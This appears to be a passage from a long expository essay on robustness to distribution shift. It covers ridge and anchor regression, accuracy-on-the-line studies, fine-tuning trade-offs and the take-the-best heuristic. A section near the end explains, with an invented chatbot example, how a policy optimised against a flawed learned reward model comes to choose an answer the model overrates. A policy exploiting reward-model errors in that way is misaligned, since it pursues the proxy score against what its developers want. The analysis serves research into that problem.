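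Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, find that the best penalty for the shifted data is sometimes negative, which enlarges the coefficients instead of shrinking them. The parabola shows how this can happen. If every effect becomes 25% stronger, the best multiplier is 1.25, which corresponds to a penalty of −0.2.

With fewer inputs than examples, the best penalty is always positive when there is no shift. Patil and colleagues prove that it stays positive under covariate shift, but a change in the relation between inputs and answer can make it negative. With more inputs than examples, covariate shift can also make it negative, for instance when the new inputs vary most in the directions that matter most for the answer. This is probably because the estimated coefficients are already too small on average with so few examples, and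 these new inputs magnify the shortfall. So expecting a shift is not in itself a reason to regularise more.

Patil and colleagues also prove that, with the best penalty for the shifted data, more examples per input never raise the risk in the large-sample limit. The harm from extra data that Nguyen and colleagues found must therefore come from using a penalty suited to the training distribution. Avoiding that harm requires some knowledge of the new distribution.

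### Exact fitting without noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, isolate another reason to regularise. The answers in their regression model contain no noise and the true relation never changes, so the usual reasons for regularising are absent. But there are more input variables than examples, so many sets of coefficients fit the examples perfectly. The set with the smallest overall size gives too little weight to the true direction and some weight to irrelevant ones.

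On new data from the training distribution, these two errors count equally, and fitting exactly is best. Donhauser and colleagues let an adversary move each input a short distance in any direction that doesn't affect the right answer. These moves change the prediction only if the predictor gives weight to irrelevant directions, so the error from that weight now counts for more. A ridge penalty reduces this error faster than it increases the other one.

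When there are twice as many inputs as examples and the attack can make moves of length up to 0.4, their formula implies that a penalty of 0.2 raises the ordinary risk from 0.500 to 0.517 and lowers the risk under attack from 0.766 to 0.746. On this scale, always predicting zero has a risk of 1.

The gain in this example is small, but the trade-off is real, and protection against such moves also covers limited shifts in the average input. Donhauser and colleagues saw a similar effect in small neural networks trained to tell handwritten 1s from 3s. Stopping training early made the networks more robust than training them to convergence. The regression model, though, needs no penalty once there are as many examples as inputs.

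### Anchor regression

All these methods leave open which shifts to prepare for. Anchor regression takes the answer from differences within the training data. It needs an anchor, a recorded variable from outside the system that makes some parts of the data differ from others, such as the region, the year or the batch. The method splits each prediction error into a part that the anchor can predict linearly and a remainder, and minimises

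average squared remainder + γ × average squared predictable part

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises errors that vary systematically with the anchor. As γ grows, the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that for each γ above 1, the method minimises the worst-case risk over shifts up to a certain strength in the directions the anchor already moves the data.

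Suppose, with invented numbers, that we want to predict harvests Y from fertiliser use X. Two regions have fertiliser subsidies one unit above and one unit below average, so A is +1 or −1. Farmers with better soil, H, also use more fertiliser, and nobody records soil quality. Let H have variance 1, and let

X = A + H and Y = X + H

The error of the prediction bX is (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H, so anchor regression minimises γ(1 − b)² + (2 − b)², which gives b = (γ + 2)/(γ + 1). Least squares has b = 1.5, because it partly uses fertiliser as a sign of good soil. The true causal effect is 1. The table shows the risk in new regions whose subsidies lie further from the average:

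| Method | Subsidy as in training | Twice as far from average | Three times | Five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares (γ = 1, b = 1.5) | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 6.50 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 4, b = 1.2) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Causal effect (b = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The causal coefficient is the safest choice if subsidies could be of any size. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that real changes are rarely very large, and that protecting against changes of any size gives up too much accuracy when they are moderate. In this example, the compromise has a lower risk than the causal coefficient until subsidies are three times as far from average as in training.

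This protection works only against shifts in the direction of the anchor. If soil quality becomes twice as variable and subsidies stay the same, the risks are 1.25 for least squares, 2.60 for the compromise and 4 for the causal coefficient. The causal coefficient is therefore the least robust predictor here, although it is the most robust when subsidies change.

Increasing γ does not always lead to the causal effect either. If the subsidy also raised harvests directly by half a unit, the coefficient would approach 1.5 instead of 1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow for anchors that affect the outcome directly, and their guarantee against shifts still holds, but the method no longer identifies the causal effect. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives another example, with two environments, where anchor regression fails to reach the causal coefficients however large γ becomes.

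### When the safety margin is too large

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* puts the benefit and the cost of robustness into one bound. It measures the size of a shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one would have to move the cases in one distribution to turn it into the other. Let D be this distance between training and target, and L the most that the loss can change per unit of movement. Apart from terms that do not depend on the method's safety margin, the excess loss on the target is at most

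ordinary training: L × D

robust training with radius r: L × (the part of D beyond r) + the extra loss that the worst shift of size r would cause the optimal learner

A larger r lowers the first term for robust training and raises the second. The paper also analyses a newer method, robust satisficing, which allows a training loss up to ε above the minimum and then picks the decision whose loss grows most slowly as the distribution moves away. Its bound is k × D + ε, where k is never larger than L and generally falls as ε rises.

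These are upper limits on the loss, so a lower bound does not guarantee a lower loss. The paper's own example shows the difference. The learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and its loss is |1 − xz|, where z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training chooses x = 1. Robust training with a radius below 1 makes the same choice, so it gains nothing, and its bound is never better than the ordinary one. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 chooses x = 0.4, which leads to different losses:

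| Method | z = 0.5 | z = 1 (training) | z = 1.5 | z = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training (x = 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Robust satisficing (x = 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The cautious choice helps when z shifts by 0.5 in one direction but hurts when it shifts by the same amount in the other.

Overestimating the shift can also be expensive. The paper simulates ten stores that order stock before they know the demand, which turns out higher than in the training data. When the assumed increase was too small, both robust methods generally cost less than ordinary training. When it was too large, satisficing could cost more than ordinary training. If early stock was cheap, the radius-based method ordered far too much and did substantially worse than the other two.

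If we know how likely each shift is, we can calculate the right amount of robustness. In the fertiliser example, the compromise raises the risk by 0.18 if subsidies stay as they were and lowers it by 0.45 if they move twice as far from average. If those are the only possibilities, the compromise is worth using when the chance of the larger subsidies exceeds about 29%. But we cannot estimate that chance from the original two regions' data.

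Varied training data can still give some guidance. Anchor regression relies on this variation, and so does a rule of thumb from Duchi and Namkoong. They sort the training examples into five groups by the size of the answer, hold back a fifth of each group, and choose the radius with the lowest loss on the worst group. If they have a small dataset from an unusually difficult part of the population, they use that instead. Both procedures worked well in their simulations but assume that future changes will resemble differences already in the data. They regard a general theory of the right radius as an open problem.

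*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) avoids choosing a radius by setting an unacceptable level of performance and calculating the smallest shift that could cause it. Suppose two systems both have an average loss of 1, and an average of 2 would be unacceptable. If the first system's losses follow an exponential distribution, the smallest such shift has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.31. If the second system's losses follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has twice the variance, the divergence is only 0.15, so the second system is more fragile.

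The calculation assumes that the shift takes the most harmful direction, so a system may tolerate much larger changes of other kinds. But the calculation can still help people choose between models that look equally good in training. Namkoong and colleagues trained two standard models on data from 2015 to predict whether people use healthcare. The models were almost equally accurate on new data from the same year, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years.

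## Do less accurate models do better on shifted data in practice?

Less accurate models usually do worse on shifted data. On most of the shifted datasets that researchers have studied, models with higher in-distribution accuracy (on new data from the training distribution) also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy (on data from a different distribution). The exceptions tend to involve large shifts, wrong labels or small differences in accuracy. Some appear only when researchers look at models they would normally discard.

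### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to modern neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on fresh data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one, then plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model.

Before fitting a line, they applied the probit transform, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2, so the scale spreads out accuracies near 100%. The table gives R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution performance that the line accounts for. A pretrained network has already trained on another, usually larger, dataset.

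| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | New photographs, collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | New photographs, collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
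| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also varied the factors most central to the accuracy-robustness explanation. On CIFAR-10 they changed the amount of regularisation, model size and training length, and they trained on between 1% and 80% of the data. All these changes moved models along the same line, so if stopping early reduced a network's accuracy on the original test set, it also reduced its accuracy on the new photographs.

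An R² of 0.99 still leaves some room for reversals. The standard deviation of the scatter around the line is a tenth of that of the scores overall, and these models range from little better than guessing to about 95% accurate. Two models whose accuracies differ by a fraction of a percentage point can easily rank in the opposite order on shifted data.

On some data, there was no clear linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. One task was to find tumours in breast tissue from a hospital that had contributed no training images and whose staining and imaging were different. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. On CIFAR-10, adding independent noise of equal strength to every pixel lowered the R² of the linear fit to 0.44.

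### Why the better model usually stays ahead

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces the line. The answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are bell-shaped around μy with the same variance σ² in every direction. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the weighted sum θ·x has mean yθ·μ and standard deviation σ|θ|, so

accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / σ|θ|)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The probit transform undoes Φ and leaves the ratio in the brackets. Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ, and add a push of length β in a random direction Δ. The ratio becomes

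(α/γ) × (old ratio) + βθ·Δ / (γσ|θ|)

With thousands of inputs, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier lies close to a line with slope α/γ. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy on the original data has 75.8% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% has 91.9%.

This result requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who knew θ would shift the inputs directly against it, which could make the last term large. The result also requires the inputs to vary equally in every direction. If they don't, adding equal noise in every direction breaks the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data, and ridge regression becomes a useful protection. This is consistent with the result for noisy photographs, where R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the added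 noise the same pattern of correlations as the photographs.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, give a different explanation, that models tend to get the same cases right. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. The photographs that the weaker model got right and the stronger got wrong made up less than 9% of the total in every pair, and less than 5% in about three quarters of the pairs.

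Suppose one model is 70% accurate and another 80%, and only the weaker one is right on 5% of the photographs. Then only the stronger one is right on 15%. The weaker model can overtake only if the shift makes the first group of photographs more common than the second. Between ImageNet and its re-collected version, Mania and Sra found that groups of this kind became at most 38% more common or 31% rarer, apart from an allowance of a percentage point or two. The first group could therefore grow to at most about 8.5%, and the second could shrink to no less than about 9.3%, so the stronger model would stay ahead. This guarantee would not hold for a larger shift or for models with less similar mistakes.

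### Effective robustness

Since more accurate models usually do better after a shift, researchers often ask whether a model does better than its original accuracy would predict. Taori and colleagues call this difference effective robustness:

ρ(f) = A_Q(f) − L(A_P(f))

Here A_P and A_Q are the model's accuracies on the training and shifted distributions, and L(a) is the A_Q that the line predicts for a model with A_P = a.

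In a made-up example, suppose a model is 80% accurate on the original data and the line predicts 70% on the shifted data. If the model actually gets 75% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is 5 points. A model with positive effective robustness or a small drop in accuracy may still do worse on the shifted data than one that started out more accurate.

Even much smaller values are unusual. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) reports that only a handful of the 204 ImageNet models tested by Taori and colleagues had a value above zero, and describes values above one point as exceedingly rare. The main exceptions had first trained on much larger and more varied datasets, such as a billion images from Instagram. So most of the models that stood out had trained on more data, rather than simply fitting the same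 data less closely.

### Inverse correlations

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used the breast tissue images again. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which produced a thousand classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, the classifiers with slightly higher in-distribution accuracy were less accurate at the new hospital. The length of training accounted for most of this pattern.

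They also trained 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the pattern more clearly. As in-distribution accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

According to Teney and colleagues, earlier studies missed such patterns because of the models they chose. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together but kept only the classifiers with ten passes, the downward trend vanished. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with almost the same in-distribution accuracy and very different accuracies at the new hospital. *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel et al., 2022) had reported such a band and no trade-off. Many benchmarks also recommend selecting the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy, which discards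 every model that could reveal a trade-off.

This is a fair criticism of studies that include only fully trained or selected models. It applies less to Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, because these included models at all levels of accuracy and followed networks throughout training.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets. In one, models sorted abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 subject categories, and the test abstracts came from a different period than the training abstracts. Another was the set of bird photographs in which the background usually goes with the type of bird. Its designers reversed that link in the test set, and researchers score each model by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background that it classifies least accurately.

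The proposed cause is the same as in the hospital example. Teney and colleagues prove for linear regression that adding a spurious feature lowers the training risk but raises the risk after the shift if the feature's relation to the answer changes enough.

But methods that build in more knowledge of the task exceed the best of these classifiers on both kinds of accuracy on the tissue images, so the trade-off isn't a limit on what can be achieved there. Teney and colleagues also say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse correlations occur.

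### When the labels are wrong

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the correlation, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. In one experiment, they trained a network to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They flipped some of the labels at random, coloured the digits so that colour partly matched the label, and continued training until the network fitted every training example. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label.

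With no labels flipped, or with 15% flipped, networks that were more accurate in distribution were also more accurate on the shifted test. With 20% or 25% flipped, networks that were more accurate in distribution did worse on the shifted test.

The wrong labels seem to have made colour worth using, even though it was a spurious feature. With 25% of labels flipped, a network that recognised every digit perfectly would agree with only 75% of the labels. The trained networks scored about 80%, so they must have got extra information from colour, which presumably matched the flipped labels as well as the correct ones. On the shifted test they scored only a little over 40%, whereas a network that recognised every digit would have scored 100%.

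The second experiment used satellite images of 30 types of object, with a link between region and label. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks in various configurations. The correlation was negative when half the labels were wrong and the networks fitted every label exactly. It was positive when the labels were correct, and weaker but still positive when half were wrong but early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller network prevented an exact fit.

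They also prove a result about linear classifiers with a few useful inputs and many nuisance features, which are inputs that contain no information about the answer. A classifier can't fit a wrong label using the useful inputs alone, so it has to put weight on nuisance features. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.1 to each of k nuisance features, and a shift moves each feature by 0.5 on average in the harmful direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Together, these changes move the classifier's score toward the wrong answer by 0.05k on average. For a case the classifier got right by a margin of 2 before the shift, the theorem implies that the probability of a mistake afterward is at least 22% with 50 nuisance features and at least 98% with 100.

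More training data doesn't necessarily improve accuracy on shifted data, because a larger sample contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with 20% of labels wrong, adding training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift. When the labels were correct, adding data raised both.

This mechanism differs from the accuracy-robustness explanation because weight on the nuisance features doesn't improve in-distribution accuracy. A learner that ignored them would do better both before and after the shift. The coloured digits are closer to the original explanation, since colour did help in training.

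### How the two sets of results fit together

The direction of the shift accounts for part of the disagreement. Sanyal and colleagues assume that the shift opposes the classifier's weights. In their simulations, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data was negative when the shift lay within about 45° of the most harmful direction, and became positive as the angle approached 90°. Miller and colleagues' theory assumes a random direction, which is nearly always close to 90° when there are many input features. A new photographer probably produces a shift closer to random, while a new hospital may change the stain that a classifier relies on.

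The relationship also depends on the size of the shift. Teney and colleagues expect the two accuracies to rise together under mild shifts, become unrelated under larger ones, and move in opposite directions under still larger ones. When the shift is extreme, no model does well. They cite published results on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on three benchmarks with severe shifts. In the same researchers' question-answering experiments, where the shifts were milder, models with higher in-distribution accuracy did better. Teney and colleagues call their ordering informal, and it is incomplete, since even a large change in something a model ignores does no harm.

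*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) also finds that distance matters, this time for detectors that learn to recognise one language model's writing and then have to recognise another's. The harder it was for a simple classifier to tell two models' writing apart, the better a detector for one did on the other, with a correlation of 0.755. For example, the writing of Gemini 3 Pro overlapped with that of Qwen and Llama models, and detectors transferred well between them. However, this result doesn't show whether less accurate detectors do better after a shift.

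For language models themselves, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the positive correlation as something to remove before asking a more interesting question, namely whether a model that does well on one shifted test also does well on another. If in-distribution accuracy drives both scores, they will agree for that reason alone. The paper therefore uses partial correlations, which measure the agreement that remains after accounting for in-distribution accuracy. Suppose two shifted tests have a correlation of 0.85 with each other and 0.9 with in-distribution accuracy (the numbers are invented). The partial correlation is

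(0.85 − 0.9²) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.21

So two tests can seem to measure the same robustness when most of their agreement comes from ordinary accuracy.

### What fine-tuning can cost

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on data for a particular task. It is a good place to look for a trade-off because the model first learns from a broad distribution and then adapts to a narrow one.

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In pretrained networks it rose to a peak and then declined. By the end of training it had vanished on re-collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although some remained on two other ImageNet tests. Networks trained from random weights never had a significant amount. The peak was higher for larger networks and for those trained on larger and more varied data. At their peak, the pretrained networks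 correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong, so they did not fit the pattern of shared mistakes that Mania and Sra rely on.

As effective robustness fell from its peak, the networks' accuracy kept rising on both test sets, including the shifted one, but their advantage over other models of the same accuracy shrank. Stopping at the peak therefore would not give the best model for shifted data. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness high at high accuracy, and none succeeded.

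In other experiments, out-of-distribution accuracy itself fell. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. Over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than linear probing in distribution and 7 points less accurate out of distribution.

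A small linear network shows how this can happen. Suppose the true relation is y = x₁ + x₂, and pretraining produced a perfect feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The network predicts vh, where the last layer, v, starts at zero. In the new training data, x₂ is always zero.

1. Linear probing changes only v. It finds v = 1, and the network is then right everywhere.
2. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together. It leaves b₂ at 1, because the data contain no information about x₂.
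3. When gradient descent takes very small steps, b₁² − v² stays constant at 1. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, which gives b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79.
4. The network now predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂. It makes no errors on its training distribution, but it underestimates the effect of x₂ elsewhere.

Training the last layer first, then the whole network, avoids the problem here because the first step leaves no error to change b₁. Kumar and colleagues found that this order was on average 1 point better in distribution and 10 points better out of distribution than ordinary fine-tuning. So most of the loss in out-of-distribution accuracy came from how the network was trained, and avoiding it did not reduce in-distribution accuracy.

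*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Among seven methods tested on six kinds of image, including photographs and sketches, linear probing had the lowest out-of-distribution robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. Both findings could be right. Linear probing keeps the pretrained features, which helps only if they already suit the task, and Kumar and colleagues claim an advantage for it only when the features are good and the shift is large.

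Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also undo the benefit of training on varied data. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) trained models on diverse data to reconstruct medical images from rapid scans, then fine-tuned each on one of four new datasets. Each model improved on the dataset it was fine-tuned on and got worse on all the others.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, recovered much of the lost robustness by averaging the weights of a pretrained model and a fine-tuned copy of it. Their main example was CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and can classify new images without further training. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, the averaged model was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods, and its accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points.

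How can an average do better than both of the models that went into it? For a linear model, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the predictions. It is roughly the same for a neural network if fine-tuning has changed the weights only a little. Suppose the original model has a squared error of 1 on both distributions. The fine-tuned copy has an error of 0.5 on the training distribution and 1.5 on the shifted one. If the two models' errors are independent and average zero, the errors of the averaged prediction are

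training distribution: (1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375

shifted distribution: (1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.625

Both are lower than either model's error alone. Real models' errors are never fully independent, but Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained networks make unusual predictions, which suggests that the errors can differ enough for this to work.

The averaged model shows that neither the original nor the fine-tuned model had reached the limit of what was possible. Comparing only those two would make a trade-off between accuracy and robustness seem unavoidable.

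### Methods built for robustness

Researchers have designed many training methods for shifted data. Some are designed to find relations that hold in every training environment, others to improve results on the group where the model does worst, and others to make data from different environments look alike. If plain training usually failed on shifted data because it exploits fragile patterns, these methods should do clearly better.

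*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods with plain training on seven image datasets, each containing several kinds of image, such as photographs and drawings. Every method used the same network, received a similar amount of tuning, and was tested on a kind of image left out of training. Carefully implemented plain training did about as well as the best alternatives. Many earlier gains had apparently come from comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one.

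This still seems to be the common view. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) write that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over plain training, though they cite earlier comparisons for this. Their own benchmark uses 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets to test methods for predicting, without labels, how well a model will do on new data. Most of these methods worked on artificial corruptions such as added noise but generally failed on natural shifts.

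Teney and colleagues' objection also applies to these comparisons. A method that gives up some in-distribution accuracy will look bad if researchers choose its settings by in-distribution accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing settings, one of which used data of the held-out kind, so this objection probably doesn't explain all of their result. Even if it did, a method that works only with the right settings is of limited use to someone who has no shifted data to choose them with.

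### Slightly stronger shifts

A method can also look robust because the test shift was mild. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on handwritten digits with little or no noise and tested them on increasingly noisy ones, using plain training and more than 20 methods designed for shifted data. For each method, the table shows the accuracy of the models that did best at a noise level of 0.32 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), and the accuracy of the same models at higher noise levels. Mixup trains on blends of two examples, VREx penalises differences in error between training environments, and spectral decoupling penalises overconfident outputs.

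| Method | Small network: noise 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | ResNet-50: noise 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7% | 57.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

The small network with plain training lost 30 points when the noise rose from 0.32 to 0.40, so performance at one noise level did not reliably predict performance even at the next level.

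The ranking of methods also depended heavily on the network. Mixup was 15 points better than plain training on the small network and 12 points worse on ResNet-50, which is about 70 times larger. With plain training, the larger network was more accurate at all three levels of noise. This is evidence against the idea that a more restricted model is generally safer, though larger networks did not do better with every method.

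Li and colleagues also examined which parts of the image two of the models relied on. The model with plain training used small local details, which predict the digit well until noise destroys them. A model that held up better used the overall shape. This supports the accuracy-robustness explanation of why performance collapses, though it doesn't identify which method will avoid the collapse.

Training on strong noise doesn't always protect against weaker noise either. On some tasks it made models robust to all the milder shifts, but on others it had little effect or made them worse. Similarly, after adapting to a new task, CLIP sometimes had nearly perfect in-distribution accuracy but lost far more accuracy than networks trained from scratch when the data shifted mildly in a way that was rare in CLIP's original training data.

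### When using a model causes the shift

In all these tests, the shift comes from outside the learner. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to choose actions that earn a high reward, the learner's own predictions can cause the shift. Developers often can't write down the reward they want, so they train a reward model to predict it from examples. They then train a policy, the rule for choosing actions, to score well by the reward model's predictions. As the policy improves, it chooses actions that were rare in the reward model's training data.

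In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when optimising a learned reward function produces a policy with high regret, meaning one that falls far short of the best policy under the true reward. They prove that regret is low if the reward model's expected error is low enough, but also that for any fixed level of error there are realistic data distributions for which regret can be high.

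An invented example illustrates both results. Suppose a chatbot has to choose one of many answers, whose true rewards range from 0 to 0.9. The reward model rates every answer correctly except one, which has a true reward of 0 but is rated 1. That answer makes up 0.1% of the training data, so the model's average error is 0.001. A policy that maximises the predicted reward will always choose that answer, so its regret is 0.9, the largest possible.

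A second reward model might rate every answer 0.1 too low. Its average error would be a hundred times larger, but the policy that maximises its ratings would choose the best answer and have no regret. The first model is therefore much worse to optimise against, even though it is much more accurate on the training distribution.

Let ε be the reward model's average error and p the training probability of the rarest answer. The policy can prefer a worse answer to the best one only if the reward model's errors on those two answers add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. Each answer has a training probability of at least p, so the two errors add up to at most ε/p, and the regret can't exceed this. If p is 0.001, an average error below 0.0001 guarantees a regret below 0.1. But for any fixed average error, p can be small enough to make this guarantee useless.

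Mania and Sra's argument about limited shifts doesn't apply here, because optimisation can take an answer that the policy gave one time in a thousand and make it the only answer the policy gives. The policy also shifts towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly, whereas the direction of the shift was random in Miller and colleagues' theory.

Developers commonly limit this shift by penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting point. They do this, for example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model learns from people's judgements of a language model's answers. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems can persist even with such a penalty.

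## Do rules of thumb and human learners succeed because they are robust?

People often judge by heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information. Heuristics are usually defended on the grounds that they save effort and are only slightly less accurate. Some psychologists make the stronger claim that ignoring information can make judgements more accurate, which they call a less-is-more effect. They have good evidence that this happens, but most of it comes from small samples of an unchanging population. It therefore shows that heuristics can protect against sampling error, but is little evidence that they are robust to distribution shift.

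### Two rules that ignore information

Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They know a few yes-or-no facts, called cues, about each city, such as whether it has a university or a football team in the top division. A cue's validity is the share of pairs in which the city with the feature is larger, counting only pairs where one city has the feature and the other doesn't. If there are 100 known pairs where only one city has a top-division team, and that city is larger in 87 of them, the football cue has a validity of 87% (the numbers are invented).

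The take-the-best heuristic has three steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Choose the city that this cue favours, and ignore all the other cues.

If no cue distinguishes the cities, the heuristic guesses. Equal weighting, also called tallying, uses all the cues without estimating which matter most. It counts the cues in favour of each city and chooses the city with more.

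In the 1970s, Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights predicted almost as well as multiple regression, and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton report in *Homo Heuristicus* that distinguished members of Dawes's audiences told him this was impossible.

A small calculation shows why it is possible. Suppose an answer depends on five uncorrelated cues, each with variance 1, whose true weights are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, plus noise with variance 1. If the cues are also uncorrelated in the training sample, regression on n examples has an excess risk of 5/n, because it estimates five weights. A learner that gives every cue the same weight estimates only one number, whose best value is 0.3. Its excess risk is

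0.10 + 1/n

where 0.10 is the sum of the squared differences between the true weights and 0.3. With 20 examples, the risks are 0.15 for equal weights and 0.25 for regression. With 40 they are the same, and with 200 regression does much better.

### The prediction contests

The early comparisons were slightly unfair, since researchers tested regression on new data but not equal weights. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) corrected this in 20 datasets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, half of them from a regression textbook. Every task was to say which of two things scored higher, for instance which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The average results were:

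| Method | Cues examined | Accuracy on the fitted data | Accuracy on new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the data best but made the worst predictions. Before seeing such results, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

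But regression may be easy to beat, so Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, compared take-the-best with six other methods, including logistic regression, decision trees, a simple neural network and a support vector machine. They used nine cues about the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people. In each of 5,000 random splits, the methods learned from some of the cities and then compared pairs of the others. Take-the-best was the most accurate at nearly every sample size. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias*, also by Brighton and Gigerenzer, reports that take-the-best did better than four other methods, at most sample sizes, on house prices, the biodiversity of the Galápagos islands and the lifespans of mammals.

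The most informative comparison is with a "greedy" version of take-the-best. After picking the most valid cue, the greedy version recalculates the validity of the remaining cues using only the pairs still undecided, and it repeats this after each pick. This accounts for overlap between cues, and it provably fits the training data at least as well as the ordinary version. The two versions have the same form and number of parameters, yet the ordinary one predicted city sizes better. The recalculated validities are estimated from fewer and fewer pairs, so they vary more from sample to sample.

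Ignoring overlap can also make predictions worse. Brighton and Gigerenzer constructed an environment in which the cues are the digits of a binary number and the answer is the size of the number. With three digits (000 to 111), the first digit has a validity of 100%, the second 75% and the third 62.5%. The second digit is always right when the first digits are the same, but its ordinary validity doesn't reflect this, and in a small sample the third digit can easily rank ahead of the second. In a six-digit version, take-the-best predicted worse than the greedy version. Take-the-best predicted better than the greedy version in another artificial environment, where every cue was right whenever it gave an answer. In both environments, variance explained nearly all of the difference between the two methods.

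Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude from such results that "a biased mind can handle uncertainty more efficiently and robustly than an unbiased mind". The contests support this for small samples, but they don't test robustness to a change in the world.

### New cities are not a changed world

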